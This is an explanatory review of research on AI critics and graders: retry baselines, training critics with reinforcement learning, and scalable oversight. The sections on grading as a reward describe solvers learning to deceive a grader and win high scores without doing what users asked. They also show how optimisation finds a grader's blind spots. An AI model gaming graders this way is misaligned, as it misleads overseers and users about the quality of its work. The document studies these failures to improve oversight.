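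### Thirteen models as both solver and critic

Cupiał and colleagues measured the retry baseline directly. They took 13 open models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters and paired every model as solver with every model as critic, including itself, for 169 pairs. The tasks were competition mathematics (Omni-MATH), programming (Codeforces), puzzles about unfamiliar languages (Linguini) and visual grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). The solver had up to ten attempts, and the critic commented after each failure. In the main experiment, the critic saw neither the answer nor a solution, but for programs and grid puzzles it received an automatic report of what had gone wrong.

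The table shows how many percentage points the solvers gained, on average, between their first attempt and their tenth.

| Task | Retrying without a critique | With the solver's own critiques | With the best critic for each solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced 56% of the gain that solvers made with their best critic on Omni-MATH, and between 43% and 51% on the other tasks. Accuracy rose by 37 points with critiques, but less than half of that gain came from the critiques themselves. The best critic's figure is also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of 13 critics on the same problems they used to measure the gain.

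A bad critic barely helps the solver. On Omni-MATH, the difference between the best and worst critics for the same solver averaged 15.8 points, which implies that solvers with the worst critic ended at about 45%, compared with 43.9% with no critic. Most of the gain came early, with the second attempt accounting for 31% to 58% of the total and the first five attempts for 71% to 87%.

The format problem affects these results too. On ARC-AGI-1, solvers' final scores were 8.7 points higher when they used their own critiques than when they retried without one. Nearly half of this lead comes from one model, Gemma 4 31B, whose first attempts were right 10.5% of the time in the retry run and 53.3% in the self-critique run. Critiques can't have caused that difference, because the first attempts came before any critique. Comparing gains instead of final scores removes most of its effect.

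#### Which solvers benefit most?

The averages hide large differences between solvers. These are the results for six of them on Omni-MATH, with first-attempt accuracy taken from the retry run.

| Solver | First attempt | Gain from retrying | Gain with best critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.7% | 7.4 | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 15.2 | 40.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.8% | 24.6 | 58.4 | 33.8 |
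| Qwen3.5 27B | 12.1% | 49.6 | 59.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.4% | 23.6 | 31.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.5% | 14.3 | 15.0 | 0.7 |

Weak solvers gained much more from a good critic's feedback than from retrying, but the feedback hardly helped the strongest solvers. GPT-OSS-120B gained only 6.6 points from its own critiques.

Part of the pattern comes from how much each solver had left to gain. To allow for this, Cupiał and colleagues calculate a normalised gain, which is the share of initially unsolved problems that the solver goes on to solve:

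normalised gain = (final accuracy − first-attempt accuracy) ÷ (1 − first-attempt accuracy)

On Codeforces, averaged over all critics, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 68.3% to about 81%, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 57.5% to 91.1%. The normalised gain, which is the share of initially missed problems that a model went on to solve, was 0.41 for GPT-OSS-120B (0.129 ÷ 0.317) and 0.79 for Gemma (0.336 ÷ 0.425). Gemma started lower but had nearly twice the normalised gain, so skill at solving a problem is evidently different from skill at recovering from failure.

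The formula assumes that every problem can be solved. On Omni-MATH, solvers as different as Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, and GPT-OSS-120B all reached between about 65% and 73% accuracy with their best critics. The remaining problems may have been too hard for any of these critics, or their answer keys may be wrong. If the practical limit were 75%, GPT-OSS-120B would have solved about three quarters of the solvable problems it had first missed, not the third that the formula gives, and its small gain would be weak evidence that it ignores advice.

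#### Solver or critic?

Cupiał and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in gain between the 169 pairs each role explains. The choice of solver explains 77% to 97% of it, depending on the task, and the choice of critic explains 1% to 12%. The workshop summary of *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* concludes that the main limit is the solver's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct attempt.

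The percentages do not establish this, because the gain in each pair includes what the solver would have gained by retrying alone, which depends only on the solver. On Omni-MATH, this retry gain ranges from 7.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 49.6 for Qwen3.5 27B, so the solver would appear to matter a great deal even if every critique were useless. The solver still matters after the retry gain is subtracted, since the best critic adds between 0.7 and 33.8 points depending on the solver. But the retry gain should be subtracted before the rest is divided between solver and critic, and the reported shares omit this step.

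Problem-solving ability was a useful but unreliable guide to which model was the better critic. Cupiał and colleagues ranked the critics by how many problems they solved on their own first attempt. In 29% to 41% of comparable pairs, the weaker problem-solver was the better critic. The figure would be about 50% if solving ability had no bearing on criticism.

Gemma 4 31B's best critic on Omni-MATH, for example, was Qwen3.5 9B, which solved only about 10% of the problems on its first attempt. That score probably understates Qwen's ability, because it reached 62.9% in ten attempts with only its own critiques. The researchers capped each reply at 8,192 tokens, or a few thousand words, so a model that reasons at length could run out of space before giving an answer. Some of the weaker models that seemed to give better critiques may therefore be capable models that did not finish their first reply.

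#### When showing the critic the answer helped

In a smaller experiment with four Gemma 4 models, some critics also saw the correct answer. This raised final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI-1.

For the other two tasks, the researchers report the average accuracy over all ten attempts. On Omni-MATH, it rose from 42.8% to 47.5% when the critic saw the answer. Showing the critic a full solution was no better, at 47.1%. On Codeforces, a reference program raised it only from 54.7% to 55.6%, probably because the critic already knew which tests had failed.

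So knowing the answer helps most when the critic could not have found it on its own. A model that doesn't know a language's grammar can't explain a mistake in it, but it may be able to work backwards from the correct translation. However, Linguini answers are short, and critics leaked more when they had the answer, so some of the 27-point rise may come from copying.

Giving both models more of the conversation also helped. In the main experiment, they received only the latest exchange. When they received five exchanges, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose by 9 points on Omni-MATH and 12 on Codeforces. The Codeforces gain was about 21 points when the critic was the better programmer and about 5 otherwise, perhaps because a strong critic can recognise a recurring mistake.

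### When a grader has to judge the revision

All these experiments use questions whose answers can be checked. For open-ended work, a model usually judges whether the revision is better, and it can miss an improvement.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted one fault in each of 2,000 answers to difficult questions about programming, mathematics and logic. They might remove the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models revised the answers with and without simulated user feedback about the fault. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the faults with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. The weaker model gained more from feedback, as in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment.

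Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each fault was fixed, with access to a description of the correct repair. Its judgments agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.81). It then compared the two revisions of each answer, this time without the description. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it preferred the one made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties.

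Some of those preferences may be reasonable, since both revisions often fixed the fault and one could be better in other ways. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed it, the grader preferred that revision in 80.9% of cases for Qwen3-8B and in only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. A fault that Gemini 3 Flash can't find by itself is probably subtle, so a grader is likely to miss it too. Such a grader would give the critique little credit for the repairs the solver most needed help with.

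Don-Yehiya and colleagues found similar gains with feedback from 1,000 real conversations. The fix rate rose from 70% to 89% for the larger solver and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are much less certain, because the grading model's judgments of the fixes agreed only weakly with people's (kappa 0.24).

### Does the critique not fit, or can the solver not use it?

A correct critique may fail to help for two main reasons. It may not address the solver's mistake, for instance because it describes the official solution and never mentions the step where the solver went wrong. Or it may address the mistake, but the solver lacks the skill to fix it. A developer would respond to the first problem by improving the critic and to the second by improving the solver or giving the task to another model.

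RealCritic uses the same model to write the critique and the correction. When a correction fails, the results therefore can't show whether the critique was poor or the model was unable to apply it.

Cupiał and colleagues can partly separate the effect of poor critiques from the solver's inability to use good ones, because they changed the critic while keeping the solver the same. Where a better critic or access to the answer raised a solver's score, the earlier critiques must have been part of the problem. This was clearly the case on Linguini, unless answer leakage explains most of the rise. On Omni-MATH, access to the answer helped little, either because the solvers couldn't use better critiques or because the critics knew the answer but may not have found the solver's mistake; the result doesn't show which. Most critics in the study had no answer to work from, so many of their critiques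 were probably false, and a solver was right to ignore those.

In *Feedback Friction* the critic always knows the answer, so false critiques should be rarer. But o4-mini still decides who was at fault by reading the conversation, and a critique can be true and specific without addressing what confused the solver. The two multiplication tasks give stronger evidence because the researchers generated the worked solutions from a fixed template, so the solutions were certain to be correct.

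In the ordinary task, the solver multiplies two five-digit numbers. The feedback showed how to break the problem into smaller products but hid their values, so the solver still had to do most of the arithmetic. Both Claude models reached nearly 100% accuracy. The other task uses base 16, which has sixteen digits instead of ten. The feedback there gave more help, filling in all the smaller products and hiding only the final sum. No solver got more than 20% of the problems right, even after ten rounds.

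GPT-4.1 mini added its own comments to the template, and the researchers acknowledge that it understood base 16 imperfectly, so bad advice may explain some of the failures. Bad advice probably doesn't explain most of them, because the solver already had correct intermediate results and mainly needed to add them. The Claude models could use a sparse critique in familiar arithmetic but not a detailed one in arithmetic they had hardly practised.

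The size of the repair matters for the same reason. With feedback, Qwen3-8B fixed most of the faults that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted, but these were small changes to answers written by a much stronger model. A small solver can restore a missing condition in a database command even if it can't write the whole answer. When a solver fails a competition problem, a critique may correctly reject the solver's approach but leave it to find another, which can be as hard as the original problem.

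## What happens when models are trained on a grader's verdicts and critiques?

Developers also use verdicts and critiques for training. They can train the critic to write more useful critiques, train the solver on critiques, or use a grader's marks as the solver's reward.

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets a reward. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

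### Training a critic to be useful

The simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate a stronger one. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) began with this method in *RefCritic*. They collected about 10,000 critiques from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, kept only those with correct verdicts, and trained two 14-billion-parameter models on them. Each critic then gave advice on AIME 2025 competition problems to the model it was trained from.

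| Solver | Critic | Correct verdicts | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | – | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | itself, untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | trained by imitation | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | – | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | itself, untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | trained by imitation | 78.9% | 51.4% |

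The trained critics gave better verdicts, but the solvers' revisions hardly improved. The Qwen2.5 result is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because only about 14% of that solver's answers were right. A critic that rejected every answer would have been correct about 86% of the time, more often than the trained one. The other solver was right about half the time, so its critic's 78.9% accuracy does reflect some skill. Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that some correct verdicts rested on flawed reasoning and some of the advice was too vague to act on.

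They therefore continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward with two parts:

R = R_verdict + λ × R_revision

R_verdict is 1 if the critic's verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. R_revision counts only when the solution is wrong and the critic says so. The solver then writes eight revisions, and R_revision is the share that reach the right answer, weighted by λ in the total reward. With λ at 1, a critique that rejects the answer of 28 in the cosine problem earns 1 + 3/8, or 1.375, if three of the eight revisions reach 152. DeepSeek's reward for critiques uses a second model to check that the named errors exist, whereas this one depends only on whether the verdict is correct and how many revisions succeed.

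Some of the eight revisions would have been right without any critique. The effect on training is limited, because GRPO compares critiques of the same solution with each other, and the retry baseline is the same for every critique that rejects that solution.

Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained for 600 steps on verdicts alone (λ = 0) and then for 300 steps with the revision reward added (λ = 1). Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after revision rose from 15.0% to 18.5% in the first stage and to 21.2% in the second. When the second stage also used verdicts alone, accuracy reached 19.6%. The revision reward therefore added only 1.6 points, and most of the gain came from better verdicts. The solver revises only when the critic rejects its answer, so with better verdicts it keeps more right answers and revises more wrong ones.

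For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the second stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered scores on two other tests. The training did make the critic better at locating errors. The critic based on this model scored 77.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 68.8 for the untrained model, although its training used no labels for individual steps.

### Why the revision alone is a poor reward

If a critic were rewarded only when the revision was right, its safest critique in the cosine problem would be "the answer is 152". A critique that explained the error in the reflection rule would earn the reward only if the solver then applied the correct rule and kept the minus sign. Training would therefore favour giving away the answer, which would make the critic a second solver. Such a critic can help only with problems it can solve, and its critiques no longer identify what was wrong with the original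 answer. Tang and colleagues screened their initial 10,000 critiques for leaked solutions, but their reward does not penalise later leaks.

A reward based only on revisions can also make the critic's verdicts worse. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three such rewards with Qwen2.5-3B on school-level word problems. One rewarded a right revision, and another rewarded an improvement over the first answer. Both made the critic too cautious, so the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but did not fix many more wrong answers. The third reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 for a wrong revision. It made the critic too aggressive, so the solver fixed more wrong answers but also changed more right answers to wrong ones.

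The third reward encourages a critic to call everything wrong. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and that objecting to all 100 leads the solver to fix seven wrong answers and spoil seven right ones. Accuracy stays at 70%, but the critic that always objects earns 63 × 0.2 + 7 × 1 = 19.6, while one that never objects earns 70 × 0.2 = 14.

Under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revisions, keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalises the critic for drifting far from its first-stage version.

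On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter solver scored 36.9% without a critic. It scored 44.2% with a critic trained by imitation, 46.1% with the best critic trained on revisions alone, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the critic trained on revisions alone. When software with the answer key supplied the verdicts instead, the solver reached 53.3% with the two-stage critic and 50.2% with the revisions-only critic. The two-stage critic therefore also wrote more useful advice, but its wrong verdicts lowered the solver's score by almost 5 points.

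Retrying does not explain the whole gain, because a majority vote over critiqued and revised answers worked better than a vote over three times as many answers without a critic.

Critique-RL doesn't need a stronger model to write example critiques. Its initial examples came from a model of the same size as the solver, and the researchers kept those that led to correct revisions. But both of its training stages use known correct answers, as RefCritic's do. Neither paper shows how to train a critic for problems whose answers nobody knows.

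### Training a solver to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, train the solver itself to write critiques. The model reads a question and an answer that may be wrong, and learns to reproduce a stronger model's critique of that answer. At test time it answers questions without writing a critique. The researchers took 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites, covering mathematics, physics, business and other subjects. GPT-4o critiqued the answers and judged about 56% of them correct.

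The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests after it had learned to reproduce different kinds of text.

| What the model learned to reproduce | Average score |
|---|---|
| nothing (untrained) | 37.8% |
| the original web answers | 35.1% |
| web answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques of web answers | 52.0% |
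| GPT-4o's critiques of web answers | 57.1% |

A model trained on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 5 points lower than one trained on GPT-4o's critiques, but still slightly higher than one trained on GPT-4o's own answers. Training on GPT-4o's critiques worked even though the researchers found mistakes in about 20% of the 50 they inspected. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, which gives the model more text to learn from, but a model trained on shorter critiques still scored 55.2%.

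When Wang and colleagues had a solver trained in this way critique and revise its own answers, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it missed real errors and objected to correct steps.

The gains also depend on the setting. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with Critique Fine-Tuning, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight tests from 32.0% to 34.8%. Wang and colleagues had used it to raise the same model's average on six tests from 37.4% to 48.6%. Zhang and colleagues trained on only about 4,000 problems, which may explain much of the difference. Different starting scores may also have contributed. On MATH problems, the untrained model scored 60.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 49.8% in Wang and colleagues'. The lower score may reflect trouble with the expected format,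 which training on any well-formatted text could fix.

### Learning from revised answers

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Critique-GRPO, trains the solver on the revisions it makes in response to critiques. It addresses a weakness of GRPO, which is that the model learns nothing from hard questions when all its answers are wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When told only that its answers were wrong, it corrected itself on 7% of those questions, and adding the right final answer made no difference. With step-by-step critiques, it corrected itself on 55%. Revealing the final answers cannot by itself explain that rise, though a detailed critique may also reveal much of the method.

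The training works as follows:

1. The solver writes several answers to a question.
2. If all of them are wrong, it revises each one with the help of a critique.
3. The software scores the revisions, selects a few, preferring right ones, and adds them to the group.
4. GRPO trains the solver on the combined group, as if it had written the revisions from the question alone.

Suppose a group contains seven wrong answers and one correct revision. The average reward is 1/8, so the revision scores 7/8 above average and each wrong answer 1/8 below. Without the revision, all the rewards would be zero and the solver would learn nothing from the group. Critique-GRPO also gives extra weight to the parts of a correct revision that the solver would have been unlikely to write on its own.

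Critique-GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 47.1% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, compared with 42.7% for the best method that used rewards alone. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, reached 68.3%, compared with 64.5%. A version in which the solver learned only that its answers were wrong scored 44.6% and 66.0%. By this measure, retrying accounted for somewhat less than half of the improvement.

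The advantage of detailed critiques over a bare "incorrect" is uncertain because most of it comes from a small number of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than four fifths of the 4.4-point lead in the average comes from two competitions with 40 and 30 problems, where the model trained with critiques solved 11 more in total. For Qwen3-8B, about two thirds of the lead comes from the same two competitions.

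The strength of the critic hardly mattered in Critique-GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B averaged between 46.8% and 48.0% with critiques from Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o or a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters, and it scored highest with the specialised critic. Qwen3-8B did almost as well with its own critiques (68.1%) as in the main experiment. The critic mattered more in Critique Fine-Tuning, probably because the solver there learns the text of the critique. In Critique-GRPO, a bad critique usually just fails to produce a correct revision.

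Solvers can also learn to use feedback better during a conversation. Untrained solvers often repeat a wrong answer after a correct critique. Klissarov and colleagues trained models on whole conversations between a solver and a critic that had seen the solution. The model learned to produce both sides' messages without seeing the solution, so it had to work out the critic's objections from the mistake alone. This let it later correct itself without a critic. The trained models changed their answers more readily, and the improvement carried over to Poker and Wordle, which were not in the training. Changing answers more readily helps only when the critique is right, so such training makes false critiques more dangerous.

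### Feedback that follows the solver's own steps

A correct critique can also be a poor training signal because of the way it is written. Kara and Ersoy (2026) studied this in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, using one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees feedback on the student's answer. Training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written, so that the model keeps the benefit of the feedback when it no longer sees any.

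The method compares the two roles at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the student's answer:

A = log P(token, given question and feedback) − log P(token, given question alone)

A is positive when the feedback makes the token more likely and negative when it makes the token less likely. If a token that begins a false step has a probability of 0.6 without the feedback and 0.06 with it, A is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training lowers that token's probability. A right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame.

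Kara and Ersoy compared giving the solver a reference solution as feedback with giving it a critique by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that had seen that solution. The critique repeated the solver's correct steps almost word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and continued from there in the solver's style.

In the cosine problem, the solver correctly begins with cos 568° = cos 208° and then applies a false rule. A reference solution might instead use 568 = 720 − 152 to go straight to cos 152°. A teacher given this solution assigns the solver's first step a low probability, even though the step is correct. Training would then discourage the correct step along with the false one. A critique that repeats the first step and changes only the second avoids this.

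The researchers saw the same pattern in the answers they examined. With the reference solution, the values were negative almost throughout, even for an entirely correct answer. With the step-by-step critique, they were positive for correct steps and sharply negative where the error began. When a solver's whole approach was wrong, the critic had to write a new solution, and the two kinds of feedback had similar effects.

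The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, was then right in 35.8% of its attempts when trained with the step-by-step critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with a plain right-or-wrong reward. The researchers trained it on 282 problems and tested it on only 30. They also picked the point in each training run that scored best on those 30 problems, which makes all three figures somewhat too high. The critique's 5-point lead over the reference solution could easily be larger or smaller on another test set.

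Small changes in a critique's wording could reverse the training signal. When the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the quoted text, and training would have reinforced the error. When the critic wrote that a step was correct without repeating it, the values for that step were negative. A person would learn much the same from any of these critiques. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the wording matters to the teacher because language models tend to continue text they have already seen.

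### Using the grade as the reward

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using a grader's marks as the reward. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which is more than a hundred times larger. The model then wrote 16 proofs for each training problem, a grader used a marking scheme to mark each proof from 0 to 7, and GRPO reinforced the better ones.

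The grader had to be fast as well as accurate, because it marked about a thousand proofs at every step. The researchers tested candidate graders on two sets of proofs. The first contained 438 solutions to 22 competition problems that people had marked, and the researchers used it to choose the grader's instructions. For the second set, which came from 60 of the training problems, they treated Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the ground truth.

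Their error measure ignores uniform leniency. For each problem, they subtracted a grader's average mark from each of its marks, did the same for the reference marks, and averaged the differences between the two sets of adjusted marks. If the reference marks are 1, 3 and 5 and a grader gives 3, 5 and 7, its error is zero. This suits GRPO, which uses only differences within a group, but a grader chosen this way could be quite wrong about which proofs should pass.

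GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, had an average error of 1.19 points. GPT-OSS-120B was hardly better at 1.16, so the researchers used the smaller model. Adding a reference proof raised the errors to 1.26 and 1.24 respectively, so they left the proof out.

Since Gemini 3 Pro supplied the ground truth, these errors measure disagreement with Gemini. If a reference proof helped the small grader find a gap that Gemini had missed, the improvement would count as an error. The increase is small, and the researchers report the comparison only for the Gemini-marked proofs, so the result is weak evidence that reference proofs harm grading.

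Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the marking schemes and graded the finished model's proofs, so its errors can affect the whole project. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of bad argument, the marking schemes may allow such arguments, the choice of grader will favour models that also accept them, and the final test will reward the solver for using them. Comparing other grades with Gemini's cannot reveal this kind of error.

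Evidence from outside this loop suggests that the solver did improve. On a test with short, checkable answers, its score rose from 57.5% after imitation to 67.5% after reinforcement learning. Its proof scores rose unevenly, from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench, whose style of marking scheme the training had copied, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another set of olympiad proofs. The solver may therefore have partly learned to satisfy a particular style of marking.

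A member of the team also read proofs of 14 problems and found no clear sign that the solver was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro's weaknesses. The team member agreed with Gemini on most of them, though Gemini was sometimes more generous. The main exception was a long geometry proof from a version of the system that repeatedly revises its work. Gemini gave it full marks, but the team member found algebraic errors and missing calculations and gave it 0. For another long geometry proof, the team member accepted Gemini's verdict because the calculation was too complex to check. Proofs like these most need an independent check, and the solver strongly prefers heavy calculation in geometry.

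### Why optimisation finds a grader's mistakes

Validation tests a grader on the answers a solver ordinarily writes. Training then shifts the solver towards answers the grader marks highly, whether or not they deserve it, so grading errors that were rare in validation can become common.

Suppose a solver produces three kinds of answers. Sound answers make up 39.9%, and the grader passes 90% of them. Ordinary flawed answers make up 60%, and the grader passes 10% of them. The remaining 0.1% are flawed in an unusual way that the grader always passes. A validation sample of 1,000 answers would contain about one of these, and the false acceptance rate would be a respectable 10%.

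Now suppose the developer repeatedly trains the solver only on the answers that pass, and the solver reproduces each kind of answer in the proportion it saw in training.

| Rounds of training | Answers the grader passes | Answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 40% |
| 5 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 40 | 91% | 86% |
| 57 | 95% | 50% |
| 80 | 99% | 8% |

At first the training works very well, because it removes the ordinary flawed answers. Then unusual flawed answers slowly replace the sound ones, because the grader passes all of the unusual flawed answers but only 90% of the sound ones. The pass rate never falls and the grader does not change, but by round 57 the false acceptance rate is almost 100%.

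Real training is more complicated than this, but graders do have such blind spots. In Mahdavi and colleagues' study, one grader gave full marks to answers that only repeated the problem.

### Comparing the grader with an independent score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. They had it score about 164,000 answers to everyday requests on a scale of 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Each grader then supplied the reward for training a solver for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, gpt-oss-120b scored the solver's answers to 1,000 other requests so that the researchers could compare its scores with the grader's over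 time.

With graders that did not reason, the training grader's score kept rising while the gold standard's score began to fall, as in the example. Using a larger grader did not prevent this. A solver trained with a 14-billion-parameter grader that did not reason failed badly, while one trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

Ordinary validation would not have predicted such a large difference, because after training the two kinds of grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of answers.

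The reasoning graders' success was misleading too. The researchers read the answers and found that the solvers had learned to write responses that gpt-oss-120b rated highly even though they did not do what the user had asked. The same approach also earned high ratings from GPT-4.1, which grades a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. In the benchmark's creative writing section, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

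The gold standard was therefore less independent than the design suggests. The reasoning graders had learned to imitate its reasoning as well as its scores, and Liu and colleagues found that the graders needed to learn the reasoning to produce high-scoring solvers. A close imitation probably shares the original's blind spots, so a solver trained to score well with the imitation will often score well with the original. GPT-4.1 is not a fully independent check either, because OpenAI developed both it and the gold standard.

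Liu and colleagues tested several changes:

- **Marking schemes.** They gave the graders that did not reason schemes written by gpt-oss-120b. The solvers still scored poorly with the gold standard.
- **More reasoning.** Graders that reasoned at greater length produced solvers with higher gold-standard scores. Since solvers could deceive the gold standard, higher scores do not show that the answers were better.
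- **A penalty for drifting.** Developers often penalise a solver for moving too far from its original behaviour, which should limit how far it can exploit a grader. In these experiments the penalty did not improve the results.
- **Warnings in the instructions.** Early trials had already produced answers designed to win high scores, so the researchers added a rule against them to gpt-oss-120b's instructions and marked off the answer more clearly from the rest of the text. The solvers deceived it anyway.
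- **Comparing answers.** Some graders chose the better of two answers instead of giving a score. The reasoning graders again produced higher-scoring solvers, and one of these solvers outranked several leading models on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts as well as in creative writing.

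## What follows for oversight when humans cannot check every answer?

Liu and colleagues read their solvers' answers themselves and found that the solvers were deceiving the gold-standard grader. Reading the answers is a safeguard only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, and model grading is one of the main proposals.

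A strong model can grade many weaker ones, but no stronger model grades it, so the model the others depend on gets the least checking. A developer could add a second grader to check the first, but the second also makes mistakes, and adding a third to check the second would leave the same problem. Graders also share many of their errors, so each new one may approve mistakes that the last one missed.

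The chain of checks has to end in something people can trust on other grounds. Experts could audit a sample of the grades, or judge narrow claims about an answer instead of the whole answer. A computer could check a formal proof. Weaker models might be able to criticise work they could not have produced, which would suggest that people can do the same.

### Is it easier to judge a critique than to write one?

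The regress would be less serious if checking became easier at each level. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group read two critiques as well, and a fourth read two critiques of critiques.

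On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the next three levels. Much of this rise came from combining several people's work. A critique of critiques, the third level, draws on two answers and two critiques, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of five direct answers, which was right 81.8% of the time. The third level beat the vote by about 9 points, compared with 24 points over a single direct answer. On civil service questions, it beat such a vote by only about 2 points.

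The researchers then had people oversee an AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, on harder mathematics questions. People got 43.8% right by themselves, and the model got 63.3%. People did better than the model when they read two of its answers (68.8%), and better still when they also read two of its critiques (70.3%). With another level of critiques, their accuracy fell to 65.6%. That is a drop of only about three questions, but accuracy also fell slightly at this level with a smaller Qwen model, in both mathematics and English. Qwen2.5-72B's own accuracy hardly changed between levels. Reading critiques can therefore help people judge work they could not do themselves, but adding levels does not keep making the task easier.

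### What an expert audit can establish

The simplest option is an audit, in which people check a sample of the critic's work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Comments by the top-rated human reviewer of each paper were correct 92.3% of the time, and the rates for the three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. The share of comments that met every criterion was 60.0% for GPT-5.2, 48.2% for the top-rated human and 36.2% for the lowest-rated one. With results like these, a developer can tell what to use the critic for and what to double-check.

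An audit estimates average quality well but can miss rare failures. If experts check 300 randomly chosen grades and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At the scale of OpenAI's code reviewer, a 1% rate would mean more than 1,000 serious errors a day. Checking more grades would narrow the range, but a second model can't do most of that work, because Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many expert labels a grader can save.

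An audit also requires experts who can recognise a bad grade. If no available expert can assess a proof or program, auditing a larger sample of grades does not help.

### Do AI critiques make human graders more accurate?

If experts cannot judge the work unaided, a model might help them by pointing out possible flaws. This idea goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise short summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. People then looked for flaws in the summaries, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques.

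People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques. Some of these flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' objections valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers.

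Since that share hardly changed while the number of objections grew, invalid objections must have increased too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. That is a good trade for finding flaws, but it would be a worse one if each objection automatically lowered a grade.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with its ability to point out the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities shrinks in larger models. A model may therefore have information about a flaw that never reaches the person reading its critique.

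#### When the assistant is wrong

A critique can also mislead the person it is meant to help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

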